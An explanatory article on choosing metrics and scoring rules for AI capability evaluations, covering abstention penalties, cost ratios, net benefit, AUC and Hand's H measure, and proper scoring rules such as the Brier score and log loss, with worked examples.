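# Choosing metrics and scoring rules for evaluating what AI systems can do

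## What is being chosen when a capability evaluation is scored?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system questions or tasks, grades the responses and combines the grades into a number. A company might use that number to choose between models, or a developer to decide whether to hold a new system back. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, define a metric as a mathematical function that quantifies some criterion of good output, and they warn evaluators not to confuse the metric with the criterion. For example, the criterion might be factual correctness, and the metric the percentage of questions a system gets right. Under this metric, a confident falsehood and an honest "I don't know" both earn no credit. Whether that is sensible depends on what people will do with the answers.

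Evaluators usually have to choose a metric or scoring rule without knowing how serious an error will be for the person who eventually relies on the system. The test questions may also differ from the work the system will do.

An *item* is one question or task in an evaluation. A *trial* is one attempt at an item, and evaluators often run several because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. A *scoring rule* assigns points to a single response, while a *metric* summarises performance over all the items.

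### From one question to a decision

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, built at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The model is prompted to answer only when confident, and it has no documents or search tool.

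A second language model compares the model's response with the reference answer, 24.8, and puts it into one of four classes. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, because it lacks the detail the question asked for. "28.0" is incorrect. A response counts as not attempted if it says that the model isn't certain and would need to check a table.

The scoring rule then turns the grade into a score. Jackson and colleagues give one point for a correct answer, subtract one for an incorrect answer and give zero for anything else, so "25" and "I don't know" both earn zero. An engineer making a rough fuel estimate would probably object to that, though someone filling in a regulatory form might not.

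The next choice is the *item weights*. AA-Omniscience counts all its questions equally. This is also a choice, though that is easier to see when several tests are combined into one index. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, a composite described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives 10% of the total weight to HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 exam questions, and 10% to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks for a system working in a computer terminal. One terminal task therefore affects the index about fifteen times as much as one exam question.

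The evaluator also needs a *method of combining* the points. AA-Omniscience uses a plain average. It subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100, which gives a score between −100 and 100. An average lets good work on one item make up for bad work on another, which is sometimes unacceptable. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office-software workflows in the same index, gives a task zero if the system breaks a guardrail (a condition that is true at the start and must stay true), no matter how many of the task's objectives the system completed.

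The same issue arises when a system attempts a single item several times. A system that solves a task once in five attempts scores 0.2 on average, 1 if one success is enough, and 0 if most attempts must succeed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government bodies, points out in *Best Practice* (2026) that these scores measure different things. It recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

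The last choice is the *action threshold*, the result at which people do something about the system as a whole. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) consider an official deciding whether to allow deployment of a system that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure they work for. One threshold they consider is the ability to generate malicious code and move through the internal network in a way that standard security tools would probably miss. They want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute about it does far less damage before the results exist than after. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adding a margin to the threshold. Developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they set the pass condition short of the level that worries them and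 measure the gap in months or computing power.

This leaves evaluators a good deal of freedom. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, proposes that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" justifying their choices, beginning with what a higher score should mean.

### The same answers, two rankings

Take two models and 100 questions. Model A answers everything. Model B declines to answer 40 of the questions, a behaviour called *abstention*.

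| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score if an error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| Model B | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55% | 50 |

A leads B 60 to 55 on accuracy, but B leads 50 to 20 if each error loses a point. With a penalty of λ points per error, A scores 60 − 40λ and B scores 55 − 5λ, so they tie at λ = 1/7, or about 0.14. A has five more right answers than B and 35 more wrong ones, so choosing A makes sense only for someone who would accept seven extra errors for each extra correct answer.

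An evaluator who reports accuracy has set λ to zero, usually without mentioning it. The exact value often doesn't matter, though. Anyone sure that an error costs somewhere between half a point and ten points can already rank B first, and the trouble starts only when the plausible values fall on both sides of 1/7. (The penalty also fixes how sure a system should be before answering beats abstaining, a level called the confidence target.)

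Real models change rank in the same way. In results Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the highest accuracy, 39%, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus. When each wrong answer lost a point, Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8. The published rates imply that GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and Claude 4.1 Opus about 31, so Claude overtakes GPT-5 at a penalty of roughly a sixth of a point per wrong answer. Grok 4, with about 39 wrong answers per 100, stays ahead of Claude until the penalty nears 0.4.

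Changing the penalty λ does not always change which model leads. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' revision of the test, on both accuracy (79%) and the score with a one-point penalty (67). Each model's score is linear in λ, so a model that leads at λ = 0 (accuracy) and λ = 1 also leads at every value in between.

Yet another metric, the *hallucination rate*, produced a different winner. It is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong rather than partial answers or abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, came third at 8%. The rate describes how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, so it doesn't show how often the model has one. Perhaps for that reason, the Intelligence Index includes both measures, with accuracy making up 10% of the total and one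 minus the hallucination rate making up 5%. With those weights, model A would earn 6.0 of the 15 available points and model B about 9.9.

### Words for yes-or-no tasks

Many tasks have a yes-or-no answer, which a system can get wrong in two ways. For example, a system might check 1,000 code files for security flaws when 100 of them contain flaws. It flags 80 of those 100, but also 90 of the 900 files without flaws.

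| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | Flaw present, file flagged | 80 files |
| False negative (a miss) | Flaw present, file not flagged | 20 files |
| False positive | No flaw, file flagged | 90 files |
| True negative | No flaw, file not flagged | 810 files |
| Sensitivity | Share of flawed files that the system flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of sound files that it leaves alone | 810 of 900, or 90% |
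| Prevalence | Share of all files with a flaw | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of the files it rates at 30%, about 30% have a flaw |
| Discrimination | Higher ratings for flawed files than for sound ones | Flawed files mostly rate above 50%, sound ones below |

This system is 89% accurate. A program that never flagged anything would find no flaws, but it would be 90% accurate because flaws are rare.

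Calibration and discrimination apply when the system gives a probability instead of a flag, and a system can have one without the other. A system that rates every file at 10% is perfectly calibrated on this set, where 10% of the files have a flaw, but its ratings are useless for deciding which file to open first. A user who has probabilities must also pick a *decision threshold*, the probability above which to act on a single file. Lowering it catches more flaws but wastes more time on sound code. This threshold is separate from the action threshold, which determines what happens to the whole system.

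### Errors by the system and errors about the system

Misses and false positives are errors that the system makes on items. People can also draw a wrong conclusion about the system from a perfectly graded test. *False reassurance* is concluding that the system is safe or fit for its job when it isn't, and a *false alarm* is concluding that it is dangerous or unfit when it is neither.

A system can easily make no errors on the test items and still leave people with the wrong conclusion about what it can do. For example, a code checker might flag every flaw in the test because its training data included those files. A buyer who then trusts it with new code has been falsely reassured.

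The harm a mistake does depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a badly worded prompt makes a capable system fail. In a test of usefulness, the buyer turns away a good product, but in a test of the ability to write cyberweapons, the same failure makes the system look safer than it is. Gekker and colleagues write that a dangerous-capability test that misses a critical ability can lead to decisions with serious risks, while one that is too strict restricts development unnecessarily and may erode the trust evaluations need when a real risk appears.

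People disagree about which of these errors to worry about. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti for the view that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions, for example, falls well short of helping a novice build a bioweapon. On this view, a pass is mostly a reason to investigate further. By contrast, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds, because a prompting technique the testers never tried, or better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), might bring out more dangerous behaviour.

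The two positions are compatible only if the testers tried hard. Failure on the first prompt is hardly evidence that a model lacks an ability, but failure after weeks of skilled effort is decent evidence. Even that evidence applies only to the users, environments and conditions of the test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with self-driving cars.

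### Why the costs are uncertain

With a price for every error, choosing a scoring rule would be mostly arithmetic. Evaluators seldom have one.

This is partly because users want different things from the same software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool. One firm may care most about *recall* (also called sensitivity), so as not to miss strong candidates. Another may care about *precision*, the share of flagged candidates who are strong, because interviews take up its managers' time. More thorough testing won't show which firm has the right priorities.

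This problem is worse for a general-purpose model, since the person scoring it may have no particular user in mind. The same model can answer pub-quiz questions and questions about drug doses. A wrong guess in a quiz is about as bad as no answer, so λ is close to zero, but for a drug dose λ could be far above one. Published scores also have many kinds of readers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, mentions business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the people who use evaluation reports.

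Some harms are hard to weigh even when the use is clear. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) discusses screening for prostate cancer, where a false negative may end in death and a false positive can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Accuracy gives the two errors equal weight, which few patients would accept, and patients also differ about how to trade one harm against the other.

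Researchers still often use accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, with a share above 50% at each. Accuracy may appeal to researchers because they can report it without defending an estimate of how bad each kind of error is. Flores and colleagues also distinguish what people know when they select a model from what they will know when they use it. A clinic may eventually know how many unnecessary biopsies it would accept to catch one more cancer, but the developer often has to choose between models before any clinic has provided that number.

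## Which metric fits when the costs of errors are known?

Sometimes the person choosing a system knows the costs of its errors. Suppose a software team has a detector that estimates the probability that each function (a short, self-contained piece of code) contains a security flaw. An engineer needs one hour to check a function, and a missed flaw takes 20 hours to repair later. Should the engineer check a function that the detector rates at 10%?

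Checking costs one hour for certain. Skipping it costs 20 hours with a probability of 10%, or two hours on average, so the engineer should check. At a rating of 3%, skipping costs only 0.6 hours on average, and the function isn't worth opening. The two options cost the same at 1/20, or 5%. (This assumes that a check always finds the flaw and that fixing it on the spot takes no extra time.)

### The threshold equals the cost ratio

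The general rule uses the extra cost of each error compared with the right decision. A false alarm wastes one hour. A miss adds 19 hours rather than 20, because the right decision would also have taken an hour. The *cost ratio*, c, is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Here it is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05.

Call the cost of a false alarm F, the cost of a miss M and the probability of a flaw p. Acting on the function has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of p × M. Acting is better when

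(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M) = c.

So the best decision threshold is c. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so if engineers' wages doubled, the threshold would stay at 5%. Flores and colleagues trace this cost model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings, where people also pay for protection whether or not the storm arrives.

The rule needs a calibrated detector. If only 5% of the functions rated at 20% contain a flaw, an engineer who opens everything above 5% will waste a lot of time, because the right cut-off on that detector's scale is 20%. In Flores and colleagues' proof, the best cut-off is the score at which the real frequency of flaws equals c, and for a calibrated detector that score is c itself. A team with enough labelled past cases can find the cut-off for an uncalibrated detector, which amounts to recalibrating it.

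### Expected cost and net benefit

The same costs can be used to rank whole detectors. For example, two detectors might each check the same 1,000 functions, 50 of which contain a flaw, and either flag each function or leave it alone.

| | Flaws found | Flaws missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Hours spent | Net benefit at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 45 | 5 | 95 | 90% | 240 | 0.040 |
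| Detector Y | 25 | 25 | 10 | 96.5% | 535 | 0.0245 |

With X, the engineers make 140 checks and later spend 100 hours on the five flaws they missed. With Y, they make only 35 checks but later spend 500 hours on the 25 flaws they missed. Y has the higher accuracy but takes more than twice as much of the engineers' time.

*Expected cost* is the average cost of the errors per case. If the costs of one false alarm and one miss add up to 1, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c:

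expected cost = (c × false alarms + (1 − c) × misses) / number of cases.

At c = 0.05 this gives 0.0095 for X and about 0.024 for Y. Those numbers are hard to picture, which is one reason to use *net benefit* instead:

net benefit = (true positives − false alarms × c/(1 − c)) / number of cases.

The factor c/(1 − c) is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of finding one flaw. Here it is 1/19, so X's 95 false alarms cancel out five of its 45 finds, leaving 40 per 1,000 functions, or 0.040. X is therefore as useful as a detector that finds 40 of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. A perfect detector would score 0.05, the prevalence, and having no detector scores zero.

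At any given c and prevalence, net benefit and expected cost rank detectors in the same order, because net benefit equals prevalence − (expected cost)/(1 − c).

X finds 20 more flaws than Y but raises 85 more false alarms, so the two tie when a miss costs 85/20, or 4.25, times as much as a false alarm. X is better if a miss costs more than that, which corresponds to c below about 0.19. The team estimated that a miss costs as much as 19 false alarms, so even a large mistake in its estimate wouldn't change the choice. Neither detector is worth using at the extremes. X is worse than no detector if a miss costs less than about 2.1 false alarms, and checking every function is better than using X if a miss costs more than 171.

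These break-even points apply to detectors that output fixed flags. If X and Y gave calibrated probabilities, the team would adjust its threshold as c changed, and all the counts in the table would change too.

### The costs hidden in common metrics

Accuracy is the special case c = 1/2, where both errors cost the same and accuracy equals one minus twice the expected cost. If the software team chooses by accuracy, it treats an uncaught flaw as costing two hours instead of 20. With equal costs, X has a negative net benefit, which is consistent with its accuracy of 90%, lower than the 95% from flagging nothing.

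*No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* argues for expected cost as the general metric for classification and points out that balanced accuracy is another special case of it. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 90% for X and about 74% for Y. Averaging the two rates sets c equal to the prevalence. The prevalence in this example is also 5%, so balanced accuracy picks the right detector by luck.

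Suppose the team moves to a better-written program in which only five functions in 1,000 have a flaw, and both detectors keep their sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy doesn't change, but X would now find an average of 4.5 flaws per 1,000 functions and raise about 100 false alarms. At c = 0.05, X's net benefit is now slightly negative, while Y's is still positive at about 0.002. Y is therefore the better choice now, even though the costs of the errors haven't changed. A net benefit measured on a test set applies only where the prevalence is similar, and positive cases are often far more common in test sets than in real work.

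F1 is harder to defend. It combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false alarms + misses).

X has an F1 of 0.47 and Y has 0.59, so choosing by F1 also gives this team the wrong detector. At a constant F1, one more found flaw offsets (2 − F1)/F1 more false alarms, which is about 3.2 for X and 2.4 for Y. This is equivalent to setting the cost ratio c to half of F1. The implied cost of a false alarm therefore rises as the detector improves, and no team's costs behave that way. F1 might do as a rough summary when nobody has thought about costs, but someone who knows c has no reason to use it.

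### When there is a quota

So far the engineer could decide about each function separately, but many users can't because their capacity is fixed. A hospital has a limited number of intensive-care beds, and a security team may have time to check only 35 functions this week. Whether the team checks a function then depends on how the detector rates it relative to the others.

*Precision at K* is the share of the K highest-rated cases that are truly positive, and *recall at K* is the share of all positive cases that are among those K. They fit this situation, and the costs drop out completely. If a detector must flag exactly K of the cases and P of them are positive, the false alarms number K minus the true positives, and the misses number P minus the true positives. Putting these into the cost formula gives a total of

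c × K + (1 − c) × P − true positives.

Only the number of true positives varies, so the detector with the most true positives in its top K has the lowest cost, whatever the value of c. Y's 35 flags include 25 flaws. If the 35 functions that X rates highest include 28, the team should use X this week, and it doesn't need to estimate the cost of a missed flaw.

If only ten functions have a high enough probability to justify an hour's work, an engineer who fills all 35 slots wastes time on the other 25, and precision at 35 won't show it. Flores and colleagues therefore restrict metrics such as precision at K to cases where more than K candidates would benefit from being flagged.

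### AUC and Hand's objection

Evaluators often compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold or quota. They then usually summarize each detector by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or *AUC*. The curve plots the share of flaws found against the share of sound functions wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUC equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen flawed function above a randomly chosen sound one. For example, if two flawed functions have ratings of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the flawed function is rated higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

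AUC is appealing partly because two researchers with the same data will get the same value without having to agree about costs. It also depends only on the order of the ratings, so halving every rating leaves it unchanged. That was useful when many popular methods produced badly calibrated scores, but it means that a high AUC is no evidence that a threshold of c will work.

In *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), the statistician David Hand argued that AUC has a deeper problem. Someone who doesn't know c but can say how likely each value is could sensibly score a detector by taking its expected cost at the best threshold for each c, then averaging those costs using the probabilities of c as weights. Hand proved that AUC is such an average, up to rescaling, but with weights that come from the detector's own ratings. If a calibrated detector rates half of all functions at 2%, half of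 the weight goes to c = 0.02.

Two hypothetical detectors illustrate this effect. Both are perfectly calibrated on a set of 1,000 functions, 100 of which are flawed, and each uses only two ratings.

| | Lower rating | Higher rating | AUC | Values of c that the AUC averages over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector V | 500 functions at 2% | 500 functions at 18% | 0.72 | 0.02 (half the weight), 0.18 (half) |
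| Detector W | 900 functions at 5% | 100 functions at 55% | 0.75 | 0.05 (90% of the weight), 0.55 (10%) |

W has the higher AUC, but a tenth of its score comes from cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss, while none of V's does. How bad a missed flaw is can't depend on which detector the team bought. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling the one with the larger number taller. At c = 0.05, the software team would be better off with V, because it would lose 600 hours to V's errors and 900 to W's. V is the better choice at every c between 0.02 and about 0.09.

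Hand's alternative, the *H measure*, uses the same weights for every detector. The default weights follow the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetric, peaks at c = 1/2 and falls to zero at both ends. Hand admits that this default is arbitrary and advises researchers who know more about their costs to use their own weights and also report the result under the default. That advice matters for rare, serious events, because the default gives c = 0.05 only about a fifth of the weight it gives c = 1/2. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) revised the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* so that it depends on the prevalence.

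### Where AUC does fit

AUC makes sense as a measure of ranking, and Hand and his critics agree on one practical case for it. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure*, consider screening under a quota that isn't yet known. For example, a fraud team can investigate only some share of transactions, but doesn't know what share because next year's budget isn't settled. Different detectors need different thresholds to fill the same quota. It's therefore no longer irrational for the threshold to depend on the detector, and the objection about shifting costs no longer applies.

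Even here, AUC treats every quota as equally likely. The fraud team would have to assume that it is as likely to investigate 95% of transactions as 5%, an assumption Hand and Anagnostopoulos consider seldom, if ever, appropriate. A team that expects to investigate between 1% and 10% would do better to average the number of frauds caught over that range.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) rejected the objection in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They noted that Hand's result holds only if users always pick the best threshold for their costs. Real users may not know how, and the best threshold on old data may not be the best on new data. The paper instead assumes that the user sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case and that every c is equally likely. Expected loss then falls linearly as AUC rises, and the weights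 on c are the same for every detector.

The mathematics is right, but it describes a user who picks thresholds at random, which is a strange way to use a detector. For that user, even a detector that ranks every case perfectly has an expected loss of 1/4, compared with 3/4 for the worst possible detector. Someone who knows c can do better than picking at random.

*A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) gives the more useful reply that a model's expected loss is undefined until someone decides how to set its threshold. The paper compares a naive Bayes model, a simple probabilistic classifier (AUC 0.791), with a decision tree (AUC 0.671), again treating all cost ratios as equally likely.

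| How the user sets the threshold | Expected loss, naive Bayes | Expected loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of cases flagged equals 1 − c | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities. Users should therefore prefer it if they rely only on the ranking, but choose the tree if they take the probabilities at face value. Each rule for setting the threshold has a matching metric: accuracy for a fixed threshold, the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) for a threshold at c, and AUC for the rule based on shares.

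This is a good reason not to discard a model with a high AUC and bad probabilities, since recalibration may correct them, but it is a weaker reason to use AUC as a measure of cost. Under the rule that matches AUC, the software team with c = 0.05 would have to check 950 of its 1,000 functions when only 50 have flaws. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves recommend setting thresholds from the scores whenever a model's probabilities are reliable.

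### Matching the metric to the decision

Flores and colleagues arrange these results in a grid. One axis is whether the user can decide each case independently or has a quota. The other is whether the evaluator knows the threshold or quota when choosing the model.

| | Independent decisions | Fixed quota of cases to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit (accuracy only if c = 1/2) | Precision at K or recall at K |
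| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUC, or the area under the precision-recall curve |

The software team belongs in the top left. A fraud team whose budget for next year is still open belongs in the bottom right, subject to the reservation about implausible quotas. Using the grid means assuming that prevalence is the same in the test and in use, and that all misses cost the same. The second assumption fails when, for example, missing a flaw in a login page costs more than missing one in a colour picker. The remedy is to weight each error by its own cost before adding them up.

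According to Flores and colleagues, most real uses involve independent decisions and uncertain costs. Their survey of 2,610 papers from 2024 suggests that researchers mostly report metrics other than those that fit these conditions. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy.

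The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the text of each paper and asked whether it involved a classifier and which metrics from a fixed list it used. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reread the papers Haiku had picked out and found the same metrics to be popular. A human check of only "a handful" of papers found that the reports of accuracy and AUC were reliable, but that whether a paper used precision and recall as metrics was sometimes a judgement call. Gaps as wide as 78.8% against 33.6% would remain even if a fair number of papers were misread.

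The claim that researchers choose the wrong metric is less certain, because it also depends on what kind of decision each classifier was meant to support. Sonnet classified the great majority of the decisions as independent, but Flores and colleagues left that result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning. If Sonnet was right, AUC was a poor fit for most of the papers that reported it. Fewer than 15% of the papers reported a Brier score, log loss or similar measure.

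## What is a proper scoring rule, and how does it handle unknown costs?

Flores and colleagues' grid places the Brier score and log loss in the most common situation, where users decide case by case and the evaluator doesn't know their cost ratio. Both scores use the stated probabilities directly, so the evaluator doesn't have to pick a threshold.

A detector gives a probability s to an event, such as a flaw in a function. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between s and the outcome, which is 1 for a flaw and 0 for no flaw. *Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the actual outcome. Evaluators average each score over all the items, and lower is better for both.

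| Stated probability s | Brier score if there is a flaw | Brier score if there is none | Log loss if there is a flaw | Log loss if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | (1 − s)² | s² | −ln s | −ln(1 − s) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

If the function turns out to be sound, the Brier score penalizes a 99% rating that it is flawed twice as much as a 70% rating, and log loss penalizes it nearly four times as much.

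The first of these scores comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to stop forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system". They were tempted to do this because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to analyse the weather. His formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those from the modern yes-or-no version. The ten rain forecasts in his example scored 0.19, which would now be 0.095.

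### Why the true probability is the best report

A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse one. Suppose an engineer is 70% sure that a function has a flaw. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 1 gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.30, which is worse because lower Brier scores are better.

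The same holds for any belief p and any report s, because the expected Brier score rearranges to

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

The engineer can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when s = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Log loss is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s), has its only minimum at s = p. If the engineer's belief is 0.7, the expected log loss is 0.61 for reporting 0.7, 0.76 for reporting 0.9 and infinite for reporting 1.

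Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, fails this test, though it looks just as reasonable. If the engineer's probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30. The expected loss is linear in s, so the best report is always 0 or 1 unless the engineer's probability is exactly 0.5. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives an even odder case, in which one ball is drawn at random from an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3, while a person who gives each colour zero has a total of only 1.

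Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. With a belief of 0.7 and a cut-off at 0.5, the engineer expects to be wrong 30% of the time whether they report 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. No lie improves the expected score, but some lies score as well as the truth, so an evaluator who uses accuracy can't tell a hesitant rating from a confident one.

### Averaging over every cost ratio

The propriety of a scoring rule is closely connected to the costs of decisions. Suppose that many software teams use the same detector, each with its own cost ratio c, and each team opens a function when the function's rating exceeds the team's c. As before, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c.

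The detector rates a function at 0.7, and the function does have a flaw. Teams with c below 0.7 open it and find the flaw. Teams with c above 0.7 leave it alone and lose 1 − c each. If the teams' cost ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then 30% of them miss the flaw and lose 0.15 on average, which is 0.045 when averaged over all the teams. In general, adding up the cost of a miss from c = s to c = 1 gives

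∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)²/2.

If the function is sound, the teams with c below s raise a false alarm, and adding up their costs from c = 0 to c = s gives s²/2. Both results are half the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the average decision loss over evenly spread cost ratios.

Flores and colleagues state this result without the factor of two. The omission can't change a ranking, but anyone who treats a Brier score as the average cost will get double the right amount. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, avoid the factor by scaling the two costs to add up to 2 instead of 1. They also show that absolute error is the expected loss of a user who picks thresholds at random.

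An evaluator doesn't have to spread the cost ratios evenly. Any set of non-negative weights w(c) produces a scoring rule:

- if the event happens, the loss is the sum of (1 − c) × w(c) over all c above s
- if it doesn't happen, the loss is the sum of c × w(c) over all c below s.

Every rule built in this way is proper, because a team with cost ratio c does best by acting whenever the true probability exceeds c. If the engineer reports the true probability p, every team makes its best decision. If the engineer reports some other value s, teams whose c lies between s and p make the wrong decision, and no choice of weights can turn their losses into a gain. For example, if the true probability is 0.7 and the report is 1, teams with c between 0.7 and 1 open a function they should have left alone, and each expects to lose an extra c − 0.7. Averaged over teams with c spread evenly from 0 to 1,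 the extra loss is 0.045. Doubling it gives 0.09, the gap between 0.30 and 0.21 found earlier.

Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of this kind. This result took over two decades to reach its present form. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) looked for exam marks that a student could maximise only by stating honest probabilities, and found a way to generate a practically endless number of such rules. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) connected proper scores with decisions between two options, where c is the ratio that distinguishes one decision problem from another.

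In 1971, the statistician Leonard Savage described proper scores with a curve that shows the expected loss of a truthful report for each belief p. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) later made this idea rigorous. For the Brier score, the curve is p(1 − p), an arch that peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. A person who always reports s has an expected loss that follows the straight line touching the curve at s, and this line lies above the curve everywhere else. The weight on each c is minus the second derivative of the curve at c, which measures how sharply the curve bends there. For the Brier score this weight is 2 everywhere, the same factor of two as before.

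### Log loss and extreme cost ratios

The arch for log loss is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its bend gives a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). We can check this weight by putting it into the sum for the case where the event happens. The factor (1 − c) cancels, and adding up 1/c from s to 1 gives −ln s, which is the log loss.

This weight is 4 at c = 0.5, about 21 at c = 0.05 and about 101 at c = 0.01. Log loss gives slightly more total weight to cost ratios between 0.01 and 0.1 than to those between 0.1 and 0.5, while the Brier score gives the first range less than a quarter as much weight as the second. Log loss therefore puts more weight than the Brier score does on decisions where one kind of error is far worse than the other, as in screening for rare but serious events.

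For Levinstein, the weight on c is the chance of facing a decision with that cost ratio, multiplied by how much is at stake. The Brier score would be exactly right for someone about to be offered a bet that pays $2 if an event happens, at a price drawn at random between nothing and $2, but few real decisions are like that. Whether to insure a house depends on whether the risk of fire is 1% or 0.01%, so log loss fits better, at least until the risk is so small that the owner stops caring. Levinstein thinks the difference between one in a million and one in ten million has practically no effect on what the owner does, but log loss still penalizes errors of that size.

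### Calibration and discrimination

A proper score combines two qualities that an evaluator may want to measure separately. For example, two detectors might rate the same 100 functions, half of them flawed.

| | High ratings | Low ratings | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector D | 50 functions at 90%, of which 45 have a flaw | 50 functions at 10%, of which 5 have a flaw | 0.090 |
| Detector E | 50 functions at 99.9%, of which 46 have a flaw | 50 functions at 0.1%, of which 4 have a flaw | 0.080 |

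D is perfectly calibrated. E sorts the functions a little better but is overconfident, since its ratings of 99.9% are right only 92% of the time. To separate these effects, replace each rating with the frequency of flaws among the functions that received it. E's ratings become 92% and 8%, and its Brier score falls from 0.080 to 0.074. The difference of 0.006 is its *miscalibration*. Then compare the corrected score with that of a forecast that gives every function the overall rate of 50%, which scores 0.25. The improvement from 0.25 to 0.074 is E's *discrimination*. The 0.25 is the *uncertainty*, which is the same for every detector on these items. Together,

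Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

For D this is 0 − 0.160 + 0.250, and for E it is 0.006 − 0.176 + 0.250, with small rounding differences. E scores better because it gains more over D from sorting than it loses from overconfidence.

The uncertainty term equals the prevalence times one minus the prevalence, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without the prevalence. If 5% of functions have a flaw, a program that rates every function at 5% scores 0.0475, which looks much better than the scores of D or E. Brier scores from test sets with different prevalences are not comparable.

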